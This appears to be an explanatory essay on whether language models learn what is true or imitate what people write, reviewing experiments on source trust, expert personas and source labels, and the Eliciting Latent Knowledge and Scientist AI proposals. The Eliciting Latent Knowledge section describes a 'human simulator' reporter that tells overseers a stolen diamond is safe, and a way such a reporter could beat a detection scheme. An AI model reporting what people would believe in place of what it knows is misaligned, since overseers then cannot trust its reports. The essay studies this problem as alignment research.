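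A model can be accurate even when most of its sources are wrong about any given fact. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created a fictional world and 100 artificial experts, who each knew a random 20 percent of the facts and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. The experts seldom made the same mistake, so the true answer was still the most common. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the model was about as accurate as an individual expert.

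A majority vote gives the wrong answer when most people share a misconception, but an imitator can still be right if the people who know a subject write more about it. Suppose 10 specialists each write 20 correct statements on a question, and 90 other people each write one statement with the same mistake. The true answer then appears 200 times and the false one 90 times. Abreu and colleagues simulated experts who wrote mainly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, even though each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts.

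None of these models had to estimate whether a claim was true or how reliable anyone was. They reproduced the most common answer and would have reproduced an error if people had written it more often. A model that is more accurate than its sources may therefore still be imitating them.

Temperature also affects how much accuracy depends on the source. In the earlier example with encyclopedia and forum headings, the true answer was the more probable one under both. At temperature zero, the imitator and the testimony model would always choose that answer, so both would score 1,000 under each heading. The difference between the headings would disappear, although nothing inside either model had changed.

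### Telling a chatbot that it is an expert

If models are accurate because they imitate reliable authors, telling a chatbot that it is an expert might make it more accurate. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the instruction helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. Each step up in education, specialisation or closeness to the subject added less than one percentage point to accuracy on average. Telling a model an irrelevant detail about itself, such as its name or favourite colour, lowered its accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

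Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that giving models an expert role reduced their accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The average fell from 71.6 percent to 68.0 percent with a short description of the expert and to 66.3 percent with a long one. In one example, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told it was a mathematics expert. Expert roles often improved writing and formatting, however. Hu and colleagues suggest that these roles make a model concentrate more on following instructions and less on recalling facts. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 open-ended questions and found that expert roles made them deeper but less clear.

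These results count against a simple version of the imitation account, in which naming a better author always produces better answers. They are easier to reconcile with a version that allows for how language models are trained to become chatbots. As *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) explains, the recent Persona Selection Model holds that this training selects and refines one of the personas learned in pretraining, and that the chatbot's behaviour results from this. If that persona already answers as well as the model can, adding the word "expert" should make little difference. Experts also seldom introduce themselves as experts, so the instruction may be a weak clue to expert writing. The effect of a favourite colour is harder to explain, since a favourite colour should not affect an author's expertise or the truth.

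### Training with the source attached

Web addresses are more natural clues, because real documents come with them. Gao and colleagues trained a model with addresses, but left them out for the last 10 percent of training. The model scored 54.7 percent on a test of common-sense knowledge when the questions had no address in front of them. Adding 4chan's address lowered the score to 53.6 percent, while adding the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, raised it to 60.9 percent. Most of the difference between the two sites therefore came from the good source raising the score.

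Invented addresses also helped. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable one for each of ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com, and the model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 percent. With the same addresses, the score of a model trained on ordinary text barely changed, from 55.7 to 55.8 percent. These are small changes from single training runs, but they are consistent with the model inferring the kind of author from the address. The model has seen no articles from an invented site and no record of its accuracy, so it can respond only to the kind of site that the name suggests.

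Training with addresses also improved the model when the test questions had none, but this improvement need not come from judging which sources are good. When the researchers replaced every address with a random string, the model did just as well on average, so apparently the labels only had to indicate which documents came from the same place. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may just organise what it learns better, "with no knowledge of the quality of each of the groups". *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores can also speed up training, and concluded that it is still unclear why such labels work.

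Source labels can also help for reasons unrelated to reliability. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping information about where news articles came from modestly helps a model with questions whose correct answers differ from place to place.

Training with source labels can even make a model worse at recognising a source when the labels are absent. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, created artificial languages from 32 combinations of grammar rules and trained some models with labels identifying the rules in half of the examples. They then had the models complete sentences without labels. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81 percent of the time, and one trained with full labels never did. Given 25 symbols, the first model succeeded 82 percent of the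 time and the second 83 percent. Probes showed that the models trained with detailed labels could not infer from short openings which rules were in use.

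## What do experiments on source trust in language models show?

Researchers who say that a language model trusts a source may mean any of three things. The model may learn more from that source than from others during training. It may favor that source when documents in its prompt (the text it responds to) conflict. Or it may name that source when someone asks which is more credible. These kinds of trust can differ in a person too, who might grow up believing an encyclopedia, follow a gossip column on a particular question, and tell a survey that gossip columns are worthless. Experiments have measured all three in models, and the results often conflict.

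### Trust learned in training

Two early studies tested whether a model can learn from its training data which of two sources to follow. Both used models that are now several generations old, but the study designs isolate the question well.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For example, one might report that a chatbot answers in German and the other that it gives telephone codes. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source, each matching one of the two. The researchers varied how often the unsourced descriptions matched TechNews, and called that proportion the reliability of TechNews. They then tested which description the model gave for the other 20 chatbots.

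| Unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Model's answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had learned to follow the source that the unattributed text usually agreed with. In the third row, it matched TechNews more than 75 percent of the time, so it was not just reproducing the proportions in the data. However, this test only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make the model behave like the chatbot that the better source described, their early results were inconclusive.

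The chatbots did not exist, so neither source could be right or wrong about them. TechNews was "reliable" only in the sense that its statements predicted other training text. An imitator would learn this too. It could treat the unattributed descriptions as written by a third author who usually agrees with TechNews, and predict that author's answer for each new chatbot. The experiment does rule out a model that learns what each source says but not how one source's statements relate to another's.

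In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) asked whether a model also changes how it learns from new text. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag standing for a source. Separate training documents contained questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always fitted these answers, while definitions with a second tag never did. For example, if a definition with the first tag said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen".

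In a second stage of training, the model saw new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions about the new aliases. When the researchers asked it such questions, the model answered more of them correctly if the definition had carried the useful tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The model had learned to reproduce both kinds of definition equally well, so it had evidently stored both but used those with the useful tag more when answering. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned how to learn without a procedure designed to teach it how.

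Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for preferring one tag, so this result goes further than the first. But the researchers define a reliable source as one whose information helps predict other datapoints, which again does not mention truth. They suggest that the model may have learned to read the tags as "the following statement is true" and "the following statement is false". Because the training data would be identical under both readings, the model could equally have learned to read them as "the question-and-answer documents will agree with this" and "the question-and-answer documents will not agree with this".

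One result fits neither reading well. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the useful tag. They say they are unsure why, and it did not happen when they combined the two stages into one.

Credibility cues that occur in ordinary text seem to have less effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models by training them on synthetic documents, and varied how credible the people and institutions in the documents appeared. It found no strong effects, although replacing technical language with lay language weakened the implanted belief somewhat. Consistency among the documents and direct restatement of the false fact mattered more.

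This is only weak evidence against a testimony model. If twenty independent sources, each right 60% of the time, agree on a claim that started at even odds, the odds in its favour rise to about 3,300 to 1, so better sources could hardly make the claim more certain. A sharper test would have a few credible documents contradict many dubious ones.

### Trust applied to documents in a prompt

Most studies of source trust put the sources in the prompt without further training the model. *The SMeL Test* (2025) did this with invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so no model could already know the answers. The researchers had GPT-4o write documents in the style of sources ranging from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan, and labelled each with a web address. They told every model to disregard untrustworthy documents. The table gives error rates, in percent, when the untrustworthy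 document was attributed to 4chan.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only 4chan gives an answer | 90.5 | 99.5 | 37.3 | 95.8 | 99.2 |
| Follow Britannica when 4chan contradicts it | 18.3 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Keep 4chan's claims out of a summary | 45.7 | 19.7 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 40.7 |

All the models could identify the better sources when the researchers asked them separately, but their answers often did not reflect that judgement. When two news articles disagreed about whether Colin Powell had worn a yellow or a pink shirt, Gemini replied that it did not know, then explained that the Reuters article was more trustworthy than the other. In another case, Gemini's plan for a summary stated that fan fiction is not a factual source, but the summary included a grant programme that only the fan fiction mentioned.

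The error rates in the first task are weaker evidence against reasoning about testimony than they seem. If a 4chan post is right about an agency's budget only 10 percent of the time, but hundreds of other figures are possible, the posted figure is still the best single guess. A model that reasoned perfectly about testimony would give that figure if it had to answer. The models' mistake was answering after being instructed to abstain. In the second task, where they had a choice, most of them usually followed Britannica, as we would expect under all three explanations.

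Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) provide more telling evidence in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product, and measured how far each model's answer shifted when they attributed the tables to different sources. They also invented the sources, so a model could judge a newspaper or a government agency only by the kind of name it had. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both named people and social media users. The combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second.

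The researchers then gave the social media side an advantage in three ways and measured how much this changed the models' preferences. The table shows the average change on a scale where 100 is complete certainty.

| Support for the claim from social media | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users, both named above one copy | 6.2 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |

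A second user making the same claim is a second witness, however the page is laid out, but by the calculation for copied reports, a repeated statement from the same user adds almost no evidence. The models barely responded to a second user and responded strongly to a repeated statement. In both settings with two copies, all of them came to prefer social media to the government as a source. Telling the models that repetition should not influence their choice helped, but in most cases did not fully restore the original ranking.

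This is hard to reconcile with a model that treats prompted documents as testimony. It also fits poorly with a model that tracks consensus, which should count the people who make a claim rather than the copies of it. It fits better with a model that imitates text, if text that states something twice tends to state it a third time.

Models' choices also depend on the names of real sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of articles or products with the same content but different source names, and asked which was better. The models chose the paper labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96 percent of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19 percent when they were about computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97 percent of its comparisons for electronics and 51 percent for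 groceries.

These models' preferences evidently vary by subject rather than following one general ranking of sources. A testimony model would need such preferences, because reliability also varies by subject. But Khan and colleagues conjecture that models have absorbed the public's perceptions of brands, and an imitator or a consensus tracker would absorb those too. The preferences also depended on superficial features. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time under its full name but only 53 percent under its social media handle. Some models weighted a source's age differently when the prompt gave its founding date instead of its age.

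### How far a report moves an answer

As *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out, most research on sources has looked at which of two answers a model selects. That choice shows which source the model favored, but not whether it gave each report the weight it deserved. Testing this requires measuring the model's confidence before and after each report.

Kim and colleagues measured the confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with and without several kinds of evidence. Both models became more confident when given good evidence, as Bayes' rule requires. An irrelevant passage should leave confidence unchanged, but when GPT-3.5 answered science questions after reading a passage that belonged to a different question, its stated confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and its accuracy fell from 67 to 53 percent. Its confidence was 0.95 after a good passage, and it was still 0.95 when the researchers added sentences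 that contradicted half of that passage.

Researchers also compared evidence from an authoritative source with evidence from an anonymous post or a private individual, when both gave the correct answer. The models were more confident after seeing the authoritative source, but not always more accurate. Judging by these results, the models respond to credibility in the right direction but don't weigh it properly.

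*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* directly measured how much weight models give a source. The researchers added a hint to multiple-choice questions that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain option was correct. They repeated each question hundreds of times to estimate how the hint changed the probability of each answer. For three small reasoning models, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same factor on average, whether that answer had been likely or unlikely without the hint. Bayes' rule prescribes a constant factor for a source of fixed reliability.

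However, the size of the change was wrong. On a question with four options, a source of reliability r that errs at random should multiply the odds of the answer it suggests by 3r/(1 − r). A source that is right 25 percent of the time should therefore have no effect, and one that is never right should rule its answer out. But when the prompt gave a source's reliability as 25 percent or zero, the two models in this test still became substantially more likely to choose its answer. The hint "the answer is not (X)" did make them less likely to choose X, so they could respond to negative evidence in another form. The professor had more influence than the friend, but the friend and the dog had almost exactly the same influence.

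Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested how much evidence it takes to change a model's answer after it has accepted a report. They gave models a source's report of the probability that a coin would land heads, and told them that either 95 or 55 percent of the source's earlier reports had been accurate. They then showed the models sixteen new tosses.

The paper's Bayesian benchmark assumes that a source is either right or uninformative. If a source reports a 0.75 probability of heads, an ideal observer should estimate about 0.74 for the better source and 0.64 for the worse one. If only four of the sixteen tosses then land heads, the probability that even the better source was right falls to about 1 percent, and the observer should base the estimate on the tosses. An ideal observer therefore gives a weak source less weight from the start and stops relying on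 a source that the evidence contradicts.

The researchers ran six models themselves, with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Of these, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the weaker source and abandoned it, and it still discounted too little. When the weaker source's reported probability rose by 10 points, the model's estimate rose by about 8, compared with 5.5 under the benchmark. Gemma-3-12B only discounted the source, Qwen3-8B only abandoned it, and Llama-3.1-8B did neither. Rewording the question changed these patterns in the smaller models.

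The same models weighed evidence inaccurately even when no source was involved. A list of 64 coin tosses and a statement of how many landed heads contain the same information, so each should count as much as 64 new tosses. Across nine models, the list counted as much as 20 to 53 tosses and the statement as much as 9 to 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the counts and added the new tosses to them, and both forms then counted as much as 58 to 67 tosses. Among the leading commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed both forms at close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the statement 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

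Li and colleagues propose that the models they studied closely keep no running count of the evidence for a belief and instead re-estimate it each time from the text in their context. This would explain why repetition has such a large effect, since a second copy adds to the text used for the estimate. It also suggests that some errors in handling sources occur because the model doesn't keep track of the evidence, and that it can correct these errors by writing out its intermediate steps.

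### Trust that a model professes

When researchers ask a model which source is more credible, its answer often expresses a clearer preference than its behaviour supports. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and observed preferences for 15 pairs of source types in each of the 13 models, 195 cases in all. In 139 cases the stated preference was in the same direction as the observed one but stronger, and in 38 it was the opposite. Gemma-3-27B had favoured younger people when tables conflicted, but named older people as more credible when asked. Khan and colleagues also found that the match between stated and observed rankings varied widely between models and kinds of source. GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between stories.

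*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two reasons why a source's reliability may have too little influence on a model's answer. The model may misjudge the source, or it may judge the source well but fail to use that judgement. Models' ratings of sources correlated only moderately with independent ratings (0.41), so misjudgement explains part of the problem. Bigger and newer models distinguished true claims from false ones more accurately, but were no better at taking reliability into account.

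A model that reasons about testimony also has to connect what people say with what they believe and what evidence they have. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies believing it. The 12 models mostly judged such sentences less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than contradictions, as people do. The oddness disappears when the speaker is only reading the first half from a worksheet, and the models' answers reflected this. With reasoning switched on, they accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often when it was read this way. The same change raised their acceptance of an ordinary sentence by 6 points.

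The researchers then tested whether these judgements came from reasoning about the speaker. A listener who reasons in this way applies a version of Bayes' rule:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each model rated how likely Robin would be to say the sentence in each of 12 situations. Separately, it rated how likely each situation was, given that she had said the sentence. If a model derived the second set of ratings from the first, it would never infer a situation in which it thought Robin would not say the sentence.

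In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it is not. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models, and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged that she would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", a sentence that is an example of Moore's paradox. Yet when told that she had said such a sentence, they accepted the same situation as an explanation. With reasoning switched on, models accepted as explanations between 27 and 58 percent of the situations in which they had judged that the speaker would not say the sentence, depending on the model family. Their written reasoning often recalled a rule about the paradox, and the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of cases.

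A model imitating what philosophers have written about Moore's paradox would behave like this. The result counts against the idea that these models judge assertions by inferring the speaker's evidence and beliefs from the sentence, at least when they give explicit ratings. It doesn't settle whether they represent the truth of ordinary claims separately from what people say about them.

### Why failures with prompts leave training open

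A model could weigh the documents in a prompt badly even if training had produced a testimony model. During training, such a model would combine thousands of documents about a vaccine into an estimate of whether it is safe, and store the result. The prompt experiments use invented agencies, people and coins so that stored knowledge cannot help. They test whether the model can make a new inference from a few labelled documents, and it may lack that skill even if its stored estimates about vaccines are well founded. A testimony model also still has to predict text, as in the forum heading example, so it might repeat a figure from a story in the prompt even if it estimates that the true figure is different.

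Later training can also distort a model's use of sources. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* describes an experiment on a small model that had been trained to ignore hints from an uninformative source and respond to hints from an informative one. When the model was then rewarded equally for following either, the uninformative source gained substantial influence, although the informative one kept more. Training chatbots to please their users may have the same effect, in which case a chatbot's deference to a dog would reveal little about what it had learned before that training.

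People can reason about testimony, yet they make some of the same mistakes. Schuster and colleagues compare the models' response to repetition with the illusory truth effect, in which people judge a statement to be more accurate if they have seen it before, sometimes even when its source is not credible. A bias towards repeated claims shows that a system weighs them badly on that occasion, but not that it lacks a concept of a claim being true.

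Good performance with prompts would be equally hard to interpret. A model trained on statistics textbooks can write out Bayes' rule for two witnesses and multiply correctly, just as the models in the coin experiment added up their counts. It could do this even if, during training, it had never treated any text as testimony about the world.

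## Does predicting what people say force a model to represent what is true?

According to one argument, training on ordinary text must give a model an estimate of what is true. What people write depends partly on how the world is, so the most efficient way to predict the text of millions of writers may be to work out the facts they are writing about. One fact can explain what many people write, just as one case of contaminated food can explain the complaints of everyone who ate at a restaurant on the same evening.

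### One fact behind many reports

If ten sources each answer "yes" or "no" to the same question, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A model that allowed any pattern of agreement among the sources would need a probability for each set. These must add up to 1, so the model would have 1,023 free parameters, the numbers that training has to determine. A testimony model needs only 11 if the sources err independently and each source is equally reliable on true and false claims. These are the prior probability that the answer is "yes" and one reliability for each source. With 20 sources, the counts would be 1,048,575 and 21.

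If facts do cause the reports in this way, the smaller model predicts them just as well. The table compares three models of ten independent sources, each with a reliability of 0.9, on questions that start at even odds. The loss is summed over all ten answers and uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Free parameters | Lowest average loss per question |
|---|---|---|
| Each source has its own habits, unrelated to the others | 10 | 6.93 |
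| Any pattern of answers is possible | 1,023 | 3.94 |
| One hidden fact and ten reliabilities | 11 | 3.94 |

The model with separate habits predicts badly because it misses the agreement between sources. The model with 1,023 parameters can capture that agreement, but it needs far more data. After 1,000 questions, it would have seen many of the possible sets of answers once or never, whereas the model with a hidden fact would have used all 1,000 to estimate each source's reliability. Training that favours simple explanations, or has limited data, should therefore favour the model with a hidden fact.

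### Predicting one report at a time

We can also write any joint distribution of reports as a chain of predictions:

P(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₀) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(r₁₀ | r₁, …, r₉)

Language models predict text in this way, one token after another. The formula has no variable for truth, so accurate prediction cannot logically require one. But the formula alone does not refute the argument from economy. If each prediction can depend on the earlier reports in any way, the chain needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 parameters, which is 1,023 again.

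But a chain can follow a simple rule. For the ten sources in the table, the probability that the next one says "yes" is 0.5 at the start, 0.82 after one "yes", 0.89 after two, and almost 0.90 after many. Each "no" cancels a "yes". A model can therefore make every prediction from the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, and if the sources differ in reliability, it can weight their answers differently. This rule is about as compact as the testimony model and makes the same predictions.

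A defender of the compression argument could reply that the running count amounts to an estimate of the truth. In the testimony model, a lead of two "yes" answers means odds of 81 to 1 that the true answer is "yes", so we could easily convert the count into odds. This reply seems partly right, since a model needs some quantity that summarises what the earlier reports have in common if it is to predict these reports efficiently. However, the same count would predict the next post on a forum whose members all share a false belief.

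### When shared opinion explains more

Suppose the general view is right on 80 percent of questions, and each of ten sources follows it 95 percent of the time, whether or not that view is right. Each source is then right 77 percent of the time. If a model's hidden variable represents the truth and the model gives each source its actual reliability of 0.77, its average loss is 3.91. Training can lower the loss to 2.68, the lowest possible, by raising all ten reliabilities to 0.95. The hidden variable then represents the general view, so it is wrong on a fifth of the questions, even if a programmer has named it "truth".

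A model could represent both the truth and the general view, with the truth influencing the general view, which in turn influences the reports. This takes one more parameter than representing the general view alone and does not reduce the loss, because the truth affects these reports only through the general view.

The extra variable becomes useful when the data contain something else that depends on the truth. One measurement per question is not enough, because if an instrument is right 90 percent of the time, a model can learn that the instrument's reading matches the general view 74 percent of the time. Two such instruments with independent errors would agree on 82 percent of questions, but a model without a truth variable would predict only 62 percent. Adding the variable would lower the loss by about 0.13 per question.

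The compression argument is therefore strongest for subjects where several kinds of evidence reach the training text without being filtered through the same shared opinion. Chemistry may be one, since laboratories publish many separate measurements. But nearly all the evidence about what a medieval king intended may come from a few chronicles and the historians who read them. False beliefs may also be harder to compress if they don't fit together. Later experiments with random and coherent errors test this directly.

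### What a well-informed human would conclude

A model could also represent what a competent person would conclude from the evidence available to people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how training could produce this by accident. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. One part of the system, the predictor, receives camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.

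In its test case, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that some of the variables describe things the camera cannot see. If the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond only because a robber will tamper with it, those variables must somehow reflect the tampering. This setup assumes much of what the compression argument tries to establish, because the predictor already represents facts beyond its observations.

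The developers then add a reporter, which uses the predictor's variables to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on human answers about cases simple enough that people can be sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
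- The **human simulator** looks only at the actions and the footage, including the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Both reporters give correct answers in the simple cases, so they have the same loss. Their answers differ if a robber steals the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. The translator would answer that the diamond was stolen, while the simulator would answer that it is safe. If the human answers used in training contain even one mistake, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake.

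A preference for simple models may not favour the translator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to its original report, considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. It also considers rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, in the hope that a simulator's answers would vary too little to earn the reward. But a reporter could defeat this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a human would consider possible.

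In ordinary text, the writer's conclusion comes between the fact and the words:

fact → evidence → writer's conclusion → text

Once we know what a writer concluded, also knowing the truth usually doesn't help us predict what that person will write. The truth can still help us predict many writers together. If a toxicologist, a pathologist and a detective separately conclude that someone was poisoned, the poisoning explains why they agree. But if well-informed people all have the same evidence and reason in similar ways, a model can predict their agreement just as well from what such people would conclude.

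### The Scientist AI proposal

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Scientist AI, a system whose training is meant to make it represent the truth of claims. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true, such as that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad prior and all the training records. The project belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025.

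The proposal relies on the compression argument, but it also changes the data and the training objective, because Bengio and colleagues expect a system trained directly on human text to imitate what people say. They argue that a good Predictor would also retain enough information to predict the next word. That does not imply the converse, that a model of text contains a model of which statements are true.

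Their form of contextualization sorts the training data into two kinds of record. A *factual observation* records a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that someone said something, together with the source, place and date. By default, text is recorded as a communication act. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions said in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². This record is true even though the claim it reports is false. Greetings and expressions of taste can enter the data in the same way, because someone did say "Hello!" or "Red is the best color".

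Factual observations are written in their own syntax, the *factual syntax*. The Predictor also uses this syntax for unverified hypotheses, so that a user can pose a factual query, which is difficult with an ordinary language model.

Very few records outside science and mathematics would be factual observations, so the Predictor might never learn to use the factual syntax on other subjects. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a requirement. Whenever a communication act asserts a claim X, the statement "X is true" must be among the latent variables that the system uses to explain it. A second model, the Explainer, can propose others, such as the author's motives. The Predictor assigns each of them a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities so that together they explain the records better. If "X is true" is the only latent variable, the calculation is:

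P(A wrote X) = P(X true) × P(A wrote X | X true) + P(X false) × P(A wrote X | X false)

*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the proposal, describes this step as forcing the model to commit itself on whether what the person said was true. The step does force the model to give a probability that the statement is true, but not to use that probability in predicting what the person says. Suppose that author A writes X half the time. The formula gives 0.5 if X has an even chance of being true and A writes it with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false. It also gives 0.5 if A writes X half the time whether or not X is true. In that case, the probability that X is true doesn't affect the prediction, so only other records can determine it.

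### How repeated claims could lose their influence

Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the benefit of contextualization by imagining that people flood the internet with "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model would become more likely to repeat the claim. A model trained on attributed records would instead learn more about the people who write such things. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the model could attribute the posts to a group with shared false beliefs, because this fits better with everything else known about the planet.

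Attribution alone would not provide this protection. Suppose the model treated 10,000 posts as independent and estimated that each was 1 percent more probable if the Earth were flat. Together the posts would multiply the odds of a flat Earth by more than 10⁴³. The model has to account for the posts' common cause, which here is a shared opinion. A model could explain the agreement of careful authors in the same way.

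### Would facts dominate the explanation?

Bengio and colleagues assume that the causal models that best explain enough data will typically give a central role to factual latent variables, meaning properties of the world other than communication acts. They call this assumption *factual latent dominance*.

They argue that states of the world generally cause people's beliefs, which cause what people say, so a model that includes the facts should predict the statements better than one that starts from the statements. They also point out that a single fact, such as a chemical compound having a certain property, can explain statements in many contexts that would otherwise need separate explanations. Facts also constrain one another. When two people contradict each other, their claims cannot both be true, even if the records of what they said are both accurate.

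The first of these arguments gives a good reason for a model to represent the causes of statements. It does not show how far back in the chain of causes the model must go, because beliefs also cause statements. "Most doctors believe that the vaccines are safe" is a property of the world, not a communication act, so the assumption could hold for a model whose most important latent variables described shared beliefs. The argument about compression has the same limitation, because shared beliefs also explain statements across many contexts.

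The argument from consistency separates truth from opinion better, because people can hold beliefs that conflict. It is weaker for careful authors, who try to remove contradictions from their work. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, was a connected mathematical system even though it was false.

Inferring causes from records alone is also hard. Bengio and colleagues require causes to come before their effects, which prevents a model from treating a report as the cause of an earlier event. But opinions also come before the reports that express them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no data could distinguish some of the causal models they allow, such as one in which mass in kilograms determines mass in pounds and one in which pounds determine kilograms. If all the evidence about a claim passes through shared opinion, a model based on truth and a model based on opinion can be just as hard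 to tell apart.

### Could "X is true" come to mean "careful authors say X"?

A latent variable's meaning depends on how the model uses it, which may not match its label. Bengio and colleagues address this with what they call *semantic anchoring*. The variable "X is true" has to help explain many kinds of record, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, deductions and statements by different authors in different periods. It also has to relate correctly to the claims that X implies and those that X rules out. The same words express the claim in someone's statement and name the variable, so the shortest description gives them one meaning in both places. A hidden second meaning would make the model longer, so it would have to improve the predictions enough to make up for the added length. Bengio and colleagues expect a wrong meaning to match some of the records but not all.

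This is a reasonable answer to an arbitrary change of meaning. If "X is true" came to mean "X appears in a long document", for example, it would soon conflict with measurements and paraphrases. But the meaning "careful authors would say X" is much closer to the truth. It could satisfy nearly all the same constraints, because careful authors accept a claim in any wording or language, draw its obvious consequences, avoid contradicting it and read the relevant measurements.

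Consistency checks can expose a variable that follows the majority of experts on each claim. Suppose one expert believes that a drug is safe and effective, another that it is safe but ineffective, and a third that it is effective but unsafe. The variable would mark "the drug is safe" and "the drug is effective" as true but "the drug is safe and effective" as false, which is a contradiction. By contrast, a variable that recorded the share of experts who accept each claim would give 67, 67 and 33 percent, which are consistent as probabilities. An average of consistent opinions is also consistent, so consistency checks cannot rule out a variable that represents average expert opinion.

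Factual observations are a better safeguard because they provide examples of "is true" that do not depend on an author's opinion, but their value depends on who selects them and how. Bengio and colleagues use "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, yet say the system should treat scientific theories as communication acts when people communicate them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a general explanation of the proposal, includes "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. If the developers accept such statements because careful authors agree on them, the examples fit both meanings of "is true".

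This could easily happen in an early version. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin suggested using language models to collect verified facts, limited at first to statements that 99.9 percent of people would accept. Bengio replied that training an early version soon was "exactly the plan". These statements would be safe to include, but nearly useless for teaching a model the difference between truth and consensus. Teaching that difference would require verified facts that most people, or most experts, had got wrong.

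Whether training starts from a pretrained language model may also matter. Bengio and colleagues say the Scientist AI should not start from one, though they think experiments that do could provide evidence about the approach. A pretrained model already represents a great deal about what people say, and fine-tuning might just attach the new factual syntax to those representations.

In his talk, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meanings of the latent variables might drift. He suggested checking whether they matched the meanings in a normal language model. This check would catch a bizarre change, but if the normal model represents expert opinion, a match would not show that the new model represents truth.

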